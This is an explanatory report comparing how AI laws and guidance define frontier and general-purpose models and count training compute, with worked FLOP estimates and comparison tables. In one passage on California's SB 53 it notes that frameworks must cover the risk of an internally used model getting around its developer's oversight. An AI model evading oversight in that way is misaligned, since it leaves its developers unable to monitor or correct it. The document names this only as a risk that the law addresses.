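# How AI rules should classify training methods and compute use: broad labels or technique-specific definitions

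## How an AI model is made and what a legal category must do

A rule on artificial intelligence (AI) has to state which models, kinds of training and uses of computing power it covers. Most legislators have chosen a broad label such as "frontier model", meaning roughly the most capable models of the day, and based it on the total computation used in training. Some laws, treaty proposals and company commitments instead single out a particular method, such as pretraining or reinforcement learning, both of which are stages in making a model.

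The choice became a public dispute in late 2026. In November Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on limits and not cross them until researchers can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. The limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026). On 4 December Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of rival Anthropic, argued that such a limit would not contain the risk by itself, because reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without changing its perplexity, according to a Chinese news report (IT之家, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*).

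Should AI rules cover models under one broad label, or name the specific training methods and uses of computing power they regulate? What benefits would more precise definitions have, and which dangerous cases would they miss?

### From first experiments to public use

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a network that predicts what comes next in a text. The text enters the network as tokens, which are pieces about the size of a short word. Training adjusts the weights, while inference runs the model without changing them. Every stage of development consists of training, inference, or both.

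The leading companies publish little about how they build their models. One of the fuller recent accounts is *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), in which a university group in Abu Dhabi released six models with their training data, logs and intermediate versions. The largest has 375 billion parameters and competes with strong open models, though not in every area with the best closed ones. Its development is a fair guide to the usual order of steps in making a model.

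**Experiments.** Developers begin by training small models that they won't release. The K2 Team used such models to choose settings for the big run, such as the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) and the mix of web text, code and mathematics. In one test, the team halved the amount of text per training step, and the error on training data fell by 2.7 to 5.1 percent across three small models. The improvement was smaller on held-out text, and in one case the error rose. The team still halved the amount of text per step for the large model. The computing used in these experiments informs the researchers' choices but does not update the final model's weights.

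**Data generation.** Developers now have existing models write or rewrite much of the training text. The K2 Team's pipelines produced roughly 10 trillion tokens this way. This work is inference, and it can require a lot of computing. *It's All Training* (2026), which documents a fully synthetic training set, reports that the whole project used 16,044 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour), including 10,804 for generating text and 4,936 for training. Producing the final data set took 6,145 of the total hours, and the rest went to exploratory work. The total excludes calls to an outside model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

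**Pretraining** creates the model. Starting from untrained weights, the K2 Team's large model learned to predict the next token across 15.1 trillion tokens. The team says this stage supplies most of a model's knowledge and general language ability and uses most of the compute. In the next stage, which the team calls mid-training, the model trained on a further 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material. The task was still to predict the next token, but the length of text the model could handle at once grew from 8,000 tokens to 512,000. The material also included records of AI agents at work, which the team chose to use here rather than save for post-training (all the training that comes after pretraining). A law with separate rules for pretraining would have to draw a line somewhere around mid-training, but no mathematical difference shows where it belongs.

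Developers then **fine-tune** the model by training it on a smaller, chosen set of data, often demonstrations of good answers. This shapes how the model responds and can improve particular skills. Fine-tuning usually takes much less compute than pretraining. The K2 Team used 330 billion tokens for it, about 2 percent of the pretraining figure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, estimated, partly from guessed inputs, that fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3 405B used about 1 percent as much compute as pretraining it.

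**Reinforcement learning** is the stage in which the model attempts tasks and its weights are adjusted according to a score. The K2 Team placed the model in an environment such as a search engine, a closed-off computer or a simulated user. A checking program scored the outcome, and the training software adjusted the weights to favour whatever had worked. The team did this separately for five fields, from web search to scientific reasoning, and then merged the five resulting models into one. The merge took a few minutes. Building the environments is specialised work. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) describes how trainers teach a model to use banking websites by building copies of nearly every step a customer might take and having the model practise in them.

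Each attempt at a task is a rollout, and generating rollouts is inference, which can take up most of the training time. In the longer of two reinforcement learning stages in *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), generation took 81 percent of the time in each training step for the smaller model and 87 percent for the larger. In the short first stage, updating weights took longer than generation for the larger model. Scoring can also require substantial compute. *Thomson* (2026) set aside 32 chips throughout each reinforcement learning stage for a second model that only scored the first one's attempts. Much of what people call training therefore consists of running the model, which is awkward for any law that treats training and inference as separate.

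The order of these stages varies too. The K2 Team did its reinforcement learning first and its main fine-tuning afterwards. The Chinese company DeepSeek first fine-tuned a set of specialist models, then put each through reinforcement learning, and then combined their skills through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of others (DeepSeek-AI, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4*).

Testing a model does not change its weights, but the results affect the model indirectly. The K2 Team, for example, tested throughout and used what it found to plan later data and training. It ran safety checks at the end.

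**Internal use.** A company can use a model internally before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* relays a claim by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic finished a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, kept it in-house, and used it to write training data and score outputs for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The claim is second-hand and dates from 2024, so it deserves some caution. If the claim is true, the unreleased model influenced what the public used, through another model, while its own weights stayed fixed.

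**Public use.** Serving customers is inference on a huge scale. It uses 44 percent of OpenAI's computing power, according to one estimate in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Inference doesn't change a model's weights, but it can change how well the model performs. DeepSeek-AI found that the smaller of its two V4 models roughly matched the larger on reasoning tasks when it could generate more text before answering.

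The division of compute among the stages varies widely between projects. Of the roughly 250,000 GPU-hours behind the model in *EngGPT2* (2026), about 235,000 went to pretraining and 4,000 to fine-tuning and everything after it. *CantoneseLLM v2* reports 1,697 GPU-hours for its main reinforcement learning stage and 327 for its other main training stages combined. However, that team started from a model someone else had already pretrained, so its figures exclude the largest use of compute. For DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, Erben and colleagues put post-training at about 20 percent of the compute. An executive at Scale AI, which supplies training data, told Kantrowitz that more than half of the company's training work now involves reinforcement learning, up from less than a quarter six months earlier. That figure covers only one vendor's work and doesn't measure compute.

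Even the published records of compute use are incomplete. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists GPU-hours for each stage of the released model but leaves out tests, discarded runs, retries and experimental branches.

### Counting the computation

A new chip does far more work in an hour than an old one, so lawmakers count operations rather than hours. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step on a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of these steps used to produce a model, not the speed at which they are performed. The totals are very large; 10^25 FLOP is a one followed by 25 zeros.

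Two rules of thumb do nearly all the estimating, and Erben and colleagues show where they come from. To process one token, the computer uses each active parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter. Text generation repeats that step for every token:

generating text ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

Training needs the same step plus a backward pass, in which the computer works out how each weight ought to change. The backward pass costs about twice as much, so it adds 4 FLOP per parameter to the first 2:

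training ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The word "active" matters because many large models send each token through only part of the network. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion for any one token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 33 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore

6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

That is just below 10^25 FLOP, the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", but it covers only pretraining. By the first rule, the model would use up the remaining 3 × 10^23 FLOP or so by generating about 3 trillion tokens, as either synthetic data or rollouts. Whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro falls under the presumption could therefore depend on which compute the law counts, and that is disputed.

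It could also depend on approximation error. The short formula leaves out some of the computation that relates each token to the others, which grows with the length of the text. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compared the short formula's 3.8 × 10^25 with a detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 percent. That is accurate enough for most purposes, but an error of the same size would put DeepSeek-V4-Pro over the threshold.

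In its guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) accepts compute estimates that developers believe to be accurate within 30 percent. It also lets them calculate compute by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed, and the fraction of that speed they actually reached. *EngGPT2* calculates 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP in much the same way, using the speeds its developers measured in the main stages.

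### The parts of a legal trigger

A legal trigger is the part of a rule that makes an obligation apply. It combines a named category, a test and a duty. For the most powerful models under the EU's AI Act, the category is "general-purpose AI model" and the best-known test is 10^25 FLOP of training compute. According to Erben and colleagues, the duties include notifying the Commission, evaluating the model, reducing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents.

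AI rules often apply to models, but they can also apply to companies or activities. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants US law to require a risk assessment before each new training run and before a company uses a model internally, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The stage of development would trigger this duty, whatever the model turned out to be.

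Even the term "model" needs a clear definition. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found the boundary between a model and a system very unclear. They propose that a model consists of the trained parameters and the network's architecture, while a system adds other components, including an interface. This distinction can affect who is held responsible for harm. In a Chinese case over obscene output from a chat application called AlienChat, the court found the application's developers at fault, not the developers of the underlying model.

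The test for a legal category can be a number, a capability or somebody's judgment. A developer can estimate a compute figure before training starts, but nobody can measure what a model does until some version of it exists. Judgment is slower and harder to predict, but it can cover cases that a number misses. Erben and colleagues note that under the AI Act, the EU's AI Office may classify a model as a systemic risk on its own assessment even if the model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP.

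Legal duties range from filing a notice to stopping work, and stricter duties need a more accurate test. A crude numerical threshold is tolerable if developers who cross it only have to notify regulators in Brussels. It is much less tolerable under a scheme like Pachocki's, in which developers have promised not to cross it.

A training method can appear in any of these places. A rule might apply to reinforcement learning runs, judge a model by the compute used in pretraining, or require repeat safety tests after each round of fine-tuning, so two people who both favour "technique-specific" regulation can want quite different laws.

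### General is not the same as vague

People arguing about definitions tend to confuse how general a category is with how vague it is. Generality is how much the category covers, and vagueness is how hard it is to tell what falls inside it. "More than 10^26 FLOP by any method" is general but exact. "Risky reinforcement learning" is specific because it names one technique, but it is also vague because it leaves unclear which runs count as risky.

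The term "frontier model" with no number attached is both general and vague. A limit on prediction error after pretraining would be both specific and exact if it stated a value and a fixed set of test text. Pachocki's proposal is similar but not yet exact, because he gave no starting value.

A rule that names a technique isn't necessarily more precise than one that uses a broad label. Lawmakers can often fix vagueness without mentioning any method, by adding a numerical threshold and a rule for what counts toward it. The counting rule is necessary because the phrase "by any method" doesn't settle whether the total includes compute used to generate tokens for training data.

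An exact rule can still be overinclusive, meaning that it covers cases that lack the risk the rule is meant to address. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission treats a model as probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A large model that only transcribes speech meets both conditions, yet it does one narrow job. The Commission's guidelines exclude such models, in a passage that PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes. The exclusion corrects the mistake but makes the rule less exact, because an official now has to judge whether a model's job is narrow enough.

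A category is underinclusive if it misses cases that carry the risk. Suppose a law aims at the most capable models and sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Kaplan disclosed in December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than that, and many of them far less. The largest may well be above the threshold, but the law would not cover a good part of the models released by one of the two or three leading developers.

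Moving a compute threshold trades covering too many models for covering too few, or the reverse. Erben and colleagues recommended in 2025 that the EU raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, because the lower figure would cover many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Their case was reasonable, but by Kaplan's account, the higher figure would now exclude most of a year's Claude models.

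## "Frontier model" and "general-purpose AI model" in current law

"Frontier" originally described how a model compared with its rivals. The Frontier Model Forum, which several leading AI companies founded in 2023, still uses the term that way. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the Forum considers a general-purpose model frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year. Such a definition never goes out of date, but it applies only to finished models, which is late for a law meant to require precautions during training.

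Legislators have therefore tied their labels to a fixed amount of computation. The European Union regulates "general-purpose AI models" and, within that group, models "with systemic risk". It doesn't use the word "frontier". California, New York and Illinois regulate "frontier models", and a bill in the US Congress would do the same nationally.

### The European Union's two tiers

Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model, and the European Commission reproduces the definition in its July 2025 guidelines. The definition opens by covering an AI model, "including where" the model learned from a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale". Self-supervision is learning from raw data without human labels, for example by predicting the next token, so the phrase describes pretraining fairly well. But "including where" makes self-supervision an example rather than a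 requirement, so a model made in another way can also qualify.

The central condition is that the model must display "significant generality" and competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", regardless of how the company puts it on the market. Other developers must also be able to build it into a variety of systems or applications. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

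Article 3(63) doesn't specify how general a model must be to qualify as general-purpose. The Commission concluded that it couldn't list the necessary abilities because models and their uses vary too much. It instead adopted the test described earlier, which is whether a model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. Language includes computer code and speech. The Commission singled out language because a model that generates it can communicate, store knowledge and reason, and no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities.

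The figure of 10^23 FLOP can be traced to recital 98, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, where the legislators treated models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general. Training compute is roughly proportional to the product of these two quantities, so it reflects both. By the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, a model with one billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens, close to the number the K2 Team's large model processed in pretraining and mid-training together.

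The Commission first proposed a threshold of 10^22, according to the comparison of draft and final texts in Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). It raised the threshold to 10^23 because its examples below that figure were research models from universities and non-profit groups, which it did not consider typical of the models the Act should cover. The increase therefore reflects a choice about whom to regulate, and the Commission did not claim to have found that models become general at 10^23.

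The test is also only indicative. A model that meets it may not count as general-purpose, and one that falls short still counts if it proves to be general. The guidelines don't bind developers. They set out how the Commission will enforce the Act, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively.

Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirement under certain conditions.

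The upper tier is for models with systemic risk, which means risk specific to the most advanced models and large enough to affect the EU market significantly. Article 51(2) presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in this tier if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and it mentions no training method. The open-source exemption does not apply to these models, and besides the evaluation and reporting duties mentioned earlier, providers must secure them against cyberattack. According to Rijo, the research group Epoch AI counted 33 publicly disclosed models from 12 developers at or above this threshold by June 2025.

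### California's definition and its two copies

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, builds its definitions in layers:

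1. A "foundation model" has a broad training data set, a design aimed at general output, and the capacity to adapt to a wide range of distinctive tasks.
2. A "frontier model" is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations".
3. That total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model.
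4. A "frontier developer" has trained such a model, or has started to, and has used or intends to use that much computing power.
5. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The word "integer" matters because some AI chips can do part of their work in whole numbers, and a law that counted only floating-point operations might leave that work out. The EU's threshold refers only to floating-point operations.

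The third layer is the only part of SB 53 that names training methods, and it closes an obvious loophole. Without it, a company could pretrain a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, use another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, and argue that the original run had stayed below the limit. SB 53 instead counts both, so the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is covered. Kaplan's objection to a limit on perplexity therefore has less force against SB 53, because reinforcement learning does raise the total. It may not raise it much, though, since a short run that adds a dangerous skill contributes little to a sum of this size.

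Under the fourth layer, a company that begins a training run intending to pass 10^26 operations is a frontier developer from the outset, even though its model won't meet the definition of a frontier model until much later.

A frontier developer's duties depend on the revenue test. Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and summarise their risk assessments in each transparency report. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion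 in property damage, from a single incident involving a frontier model.

A round of fine-tuning can matter under SB 53 both as compute and as a change to the model. If the change makes the model "substantially modified", the developer must publish a new transparency report before or at release. The compute rule is the same for every developer, but each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides when a modification is substantial, so that standard can differ between companies.

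The law requires the framework, transparency reports and incident reports only for frontier models. For other foundation models, including those made by a frontier developer, it only encourages incident reports. Anthropic could be a large frontier developer because of one very large model and still owe no transparency report for the Claude models that Kaplan places below 10^26.

In SB 53's findings, California's legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. They also told the state's Department of Technology to review the bill's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must prefer definitions that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. It can only recommend changes, so the compute threshold stays at 10^26 operations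 until the legislature changes it.

**New York**'s governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's definitions almost word for word, including the 10^26 figure, the clause on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the $500 million revenue test. It dropped the original act's separate clause for some distilled models, which A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes.

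New York's act differs from California's mostly in the duties it imposes. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and large developers must file a disclosure statement and help pay for the office that oversees them. The act exempts accredited New York universities doing academic research, and it applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state.

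**Illinois** became the third state to adopt the template when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* keeps the three-part foundation model definition, the 10^26 figure, the clause on later training and the revenue test. Its definition of a frontier developer covers anyone who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model, but omits California's reference to the computing power a developer "intends to use", so it is less clear whether a company halfway through a large training run already counts as a frontier developer.

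Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits. Large developers must file disclosure statements from January 2027, and from January 2028 they must also publish frameworks and hire auditors. The auditors will check whether a company has complied with the act, not classify its training methods.

### The federal bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The bill, H.R. 9925, went to two House committees, and in September *US HB9925* (LegiScan, 2026) still listed it as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee.

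The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) closely follows California's definition of a frontier model. It covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning "or other substantial modification". California wrote "material modifications", but the federal drafters used a term that the bill defines elsewhere as a significant change in how a company *deploys* a model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. That definition makes little sense in a calculation of training compute, because releasing weights takes essentially none. The bill orders a new Under Secretary of Commerce to write detailed criteria for substantial modifications within 180 days of enactment, which may resolve the problem.

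The federal bill's company tests differ more from the states'. A large frontier developer has had revenue above $50 million over the previous three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a very large frontier developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. A well-funded start-up with few customers could therefore count as large under the federal bill but not under SB 53.

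Large developers would have to publish a risk framework and undergo annual audits. Very large ones would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development or use. States could no longer impose their own rules on frontier-model transparency, audits or incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of that clause.

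The bill lets the Under Secretary "increase" the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it, which looks like a mistake. It also tells the Under Secretary to set the threshold wherever it best separates models that present catastrophic risk from those that don't. If training keeps getting more efficient, the best threshold could be below 10^26, and officials would have to go back to Congress to lower it.

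### Earlier attempts to split the category

Section 4.2(b) of President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required reports to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. This was apparently because a model of genomes might help someone design a pathogen even if it was far smaller than a leading chatbot. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

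The order set different thresholds depending on the content of the training data. The developer of a model trained on biological data faced the lower threshold whether it used pretraining, fine-tuning or any other method.

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, split its category by technique. Its main definition covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. A second definition covered models made by fine-tuning one of those, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Below that compute threshold, the fine-tuned model counted as a derivative of the original. The threshold therefore helped determine whether the original developer or the company doing the fine-tuning was responsible for the result.

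Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, partly because it focused on the largest models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He then convened a working group, whose report led to SB 53. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor". SB 53 kept the compute threshold of 10^26 operations and included fine-tuning in the compute counted toward it.

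No current law retains any of these splits or New York's distillation clause. This is weak evidence that such categories fail in practice, because each split disappeared as part of a larger political decision, before anyone had much chance to see how it worked. SB 1047 never took effect, New York amended its act before the start date, and the executive order lasted about fifteen months.

### The texts side by side

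| Text and status | Category | Training methods it mentions | Number | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, lower tier (in force) | General-purpose AI model | Self-supervision, as an example | 10^23 FLOP plus language, image or video output (Commission guidance) | Documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training content |
| EU AI Act, upper tier (in force) | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | None | 10^25 FLOP (a presumption) | Lower-tier duties plus notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity |
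| California SB 53 (in force) | Frontier model | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as parts of the total | 10^26 operations; $500 million revenue for the heavier duties | Transparency and incident reports; for large developers, a risk framework and reports on internal use |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier model | Same as California | Same as California | Similar to California, with 72-hour incident reports and a disclosure statement |
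| Illinois SB 315 (duties start in 2027 and 2028) | Frontier model | Same as California | Same as California | Similar to New York, with annual independent audits |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | Frontier model | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as parts of the total | 10^26 operations; revenue and spending tests for the heavier duties | Transparency and incident reports, audits, outside verification; possible emergency orders |
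| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Models above a reporting threshold | None; a separate line for biological sequence data | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological models | Reports to the federal government on training, security and test results |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Covered model | Fine-tuning, with its own threshold | 10^26 operations and $100 million; 3 × 10^25 and $10 million for fine-tuning | Safety protocol, means of shutting the model down, audits |

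The middle column is the relevant one for choosing between broad and technique-specific rules. Three state laws and the federal bill name fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but only to count their compute toward one total. No duty in those texts depends on which method a developer used. A company that did nearly all of its training by reinforcement learning would owe the same reports as one that did nearly all of it by pretraining. The EU reaches much the same result with the word "cumulative".

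Naming training methods still has some value in a broad law because it leaves a developer less room to argue that a later stage of training doesn't count. But it also makes disputes more likely over methods the list leaves out.

### A model that never leaves the company

Suppose a company trains a general model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and never releases it. The company's engineers use it to write code and produce training data for other models.

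In the EU, it is unclear whether the duties cover a model that its developer uses only internally. They fall on providers that place a model on the market, and Article 3(63) excludes models used for research and development before that point. But recital 97 suggests that the exemption for internal use is limited to purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. If SemiAnalysis was right that Anthropic used the unreleased Claude 3.5 Opus to help train Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that use looks fairly essential to a product. The company could reply that the product was Sonnet and that Opus was only a tool for making it.

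Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, cites legal research by Matteo Pistillo that finds the Act applies to internally deployed AI systems with only narrow exceptions. Ansari adds that nobody has properly worked out what the duties would require when a company only runs such a model internally. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 FLOP, according to Rijo, but a model can cross that threshold long before anyone decides whether to sell it.

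California's definition avoids most of this because a model qualifies as a frontier model through its training, whether or not anyone outside the company ever uses it. A large developer's framework must cover the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. In his survey of compute thresholds, Ansari finds that the EU Act and the revoked executive order attach no obligation to inference. SB 53's threshold doesn't count inference either, but the required summaries do attach a duty to running a model.

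The public would learn little about the model in this example. The transparency report is due only when a company "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law. A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million wouldn't have to send summaries, but would still have to report a critical incident.

New York and Illinois also require large developers to provide internal-use summaries. New York's RAISE Act has a geographical limit, so a model that a company trains in Texas and uses only in California seems to fall outside it. The FRONTIER Act would go furthest, because an emergency order under it could stop internal use before any release.

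### A large model with a narrow job

The Commission lists a weather-prediction model trained with 10^24 FLOP as out of scope, even though that is ten times the EU's indicative figure for a general-purpose model. The model can't generate language, or images or video from text, and it performs only a narrow set of tasks. The presumption at 10^25 FLOP applies only to models that are already general-purpose, so a pure weather model could pass that figure too, and its provider would still have no duties under this part of the Act.

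A less clear-cut example from the Commission is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that composes music from written prompts and sings the lyrics. It meets the indicative test because it generates language, but the Commission would still exclude it if it performed well only at music. A chess model, by contrast, clearly fails the output test.

The state laws have the same result because of how they define a foundation model. A weather model trained with more than 10^26 operations would meet the compute threshold, but it isn't designed for general output or adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The federal bill contains the same conditions.

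This is surely right for weather, but the case is harder if the 10^24 FLOP went into learning DNA sequences from thousands of organisms. The EU test would probably exclude this model too, since it generates neither language nor images. One could argue that it is a foundation model under California law, because its data are broad and biologists could use it for many purposes. But it would have only a hundredth of the compute needed to be a frontier model. SB 53 would place no duty on its developer, even though the law lists help with biological weapons among its catastrophic risks.

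Executive Order 14110 would have treated the two models differently. The weather model was far below the general threshold of 10^26, while the DNA model was at ten times the biological threshold. This separate biological threshold is the best argument among these texts for a more specific category, because a single compute threshold can't distinguish between two narrow models of the same size when only one could help someone make a weapon.

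The biological threshold also had faults. It would have covered both a model that designs enzymes for laundry detergent and one that could redesign a virus. The word "primarily" also created a loophole. A developer could have added enough ordinary text to the training data that biological sequences were no longer its main component, and the threshold for that model would have been a thousand times higher.

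## What counts as training compute

If a law adds up compute from all training methods, someone must still decide which operations count. This mattered little when the EU drafted the AI Act, because pretraining then made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now rely much more on distillation, reinforcement learning and synthetic data (training material generated by other models). These methods can use a lot of compute, which current rules often fail to account for.

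The Act only partly defines what counts as training compute. Its 10^25 threshold applies to "cumulative" compute, which recital 111 says includes activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". The recital doesn't mention rollouts, failed runs or merged models.

Three sets of guidance address this gap. The European Commission added an annex on counting training compute to its July 2025 guidelines. Erben and colleagues proposed a separate framework in their study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, but it represents their views, not official policy. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* contains the industry's recommendations.

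### Two ways to draw the line

The European Commission tells developers to count all compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". It chose to give examples of what to include rather than a complete list because training methods are too varied and change too quickly.

That broad rule applies only to the 10^25 threshold. For the 10^23 figure that helps identify a general-purpose model, the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to updating the model's weights. A developer can therefore have two different but correct totals for the same model.

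Erben and colleagues would count a computation as training compute if it directly updates the final model's weights or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. They would leave out work that another developer could easily reuse, since they see it as closer to preparing a data set than to training a particular model.

Erben and colleagues' main example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11. Counting only weight updates would have missed more than 99 percent of the compute. They include the search because the positions it produced reflected how the program played at the time and would have been much less useful for training a different program.

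### What goes in and what stays out

| Operation | European Commission, for the 10^25 threshold | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight updates in pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | In | In | In |
| Rollouts | In under the general rule, though not named | In | Not addressed |
| Private synthetic data | In, with rejected samples | Out if reusable | Not addressed |
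| Public synthetic data | Out | Out if reusable | Not addressed |
| Training a separate teacher or reward model | Out | Usually out | Not addressed |
| Experiments and abandoned runs | Out | Out | Out |
| Evaluation | Out if purely diagnostic | Out under the two-question test | Not addressed |
| Merged models | Compute behind all the merged weights | Shared base once, plus each branch | All of it, if the parts train further together |

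Rollouts, the scored attempts a model learns from, almost certainly count toward the 10^25 threshold, even though the European Commission doesn't name them, because the compute that generates them contributes to the model's capabilities. It is less clear whether they belong in the narrower count for 10^23, because generating an attempt doesn't itself change any weights. Erben and colleagues explicitly include reinforcement learning in which a model's outputs determine what it trains on next. They add that companies have disclosed too little about training for reasoning to allow definitive guidance.

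Another of their examples shows a weakness in the two-question test. To train Tülu 405B, an open model from the research institute AllenAI, the developers had the model and several outside models answer a set of prompts. Another model graded the answers, and training then pushed Tülu towards the higher-graded answer in each pair. Erben and colleagues exclude the compute used to produce the answers and grades, since other developers could reuse them. They include the compute used to calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer, because those probabilities are useless for training anything else.

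But Tülu generated some of the excluded answers itself, much as a model generates its own rollouts. A saved copy generated them before this stage of training began, whereas in reinforcement learning the model usually keeps generating new attempts as it changes. A developer could generate rollouts in a few large batches from a saved copy and argue that they are reusable data. The Commission's rule is harder to avoid in this way because private training data counts regardless of which model generated it or when.

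The Tülu case also shows how little compute a useful technique can need. The part that counts took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the original model's training compute. This stage of training raised the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. Erben and colleagues would let developers leave small items out of detailed tracking if together they make up less than 20 percent of the total. Regulators could still demand a count if a technique looked risky.

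The official rules and the study differ most on synthetic data. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count, because the developer had to generate them all to find the best 10. Publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt, since developers may not be able to tell it apart from other public text.

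Under the exemption, two identical models can have different compute totals. The K2 Team released its training data, so the compute used to generate its roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens may not count. A company that generated the same text and kept it private would have to include that compute. Publishing data just to lower a total would have a serious drawback, though, because competitors could use the data too.

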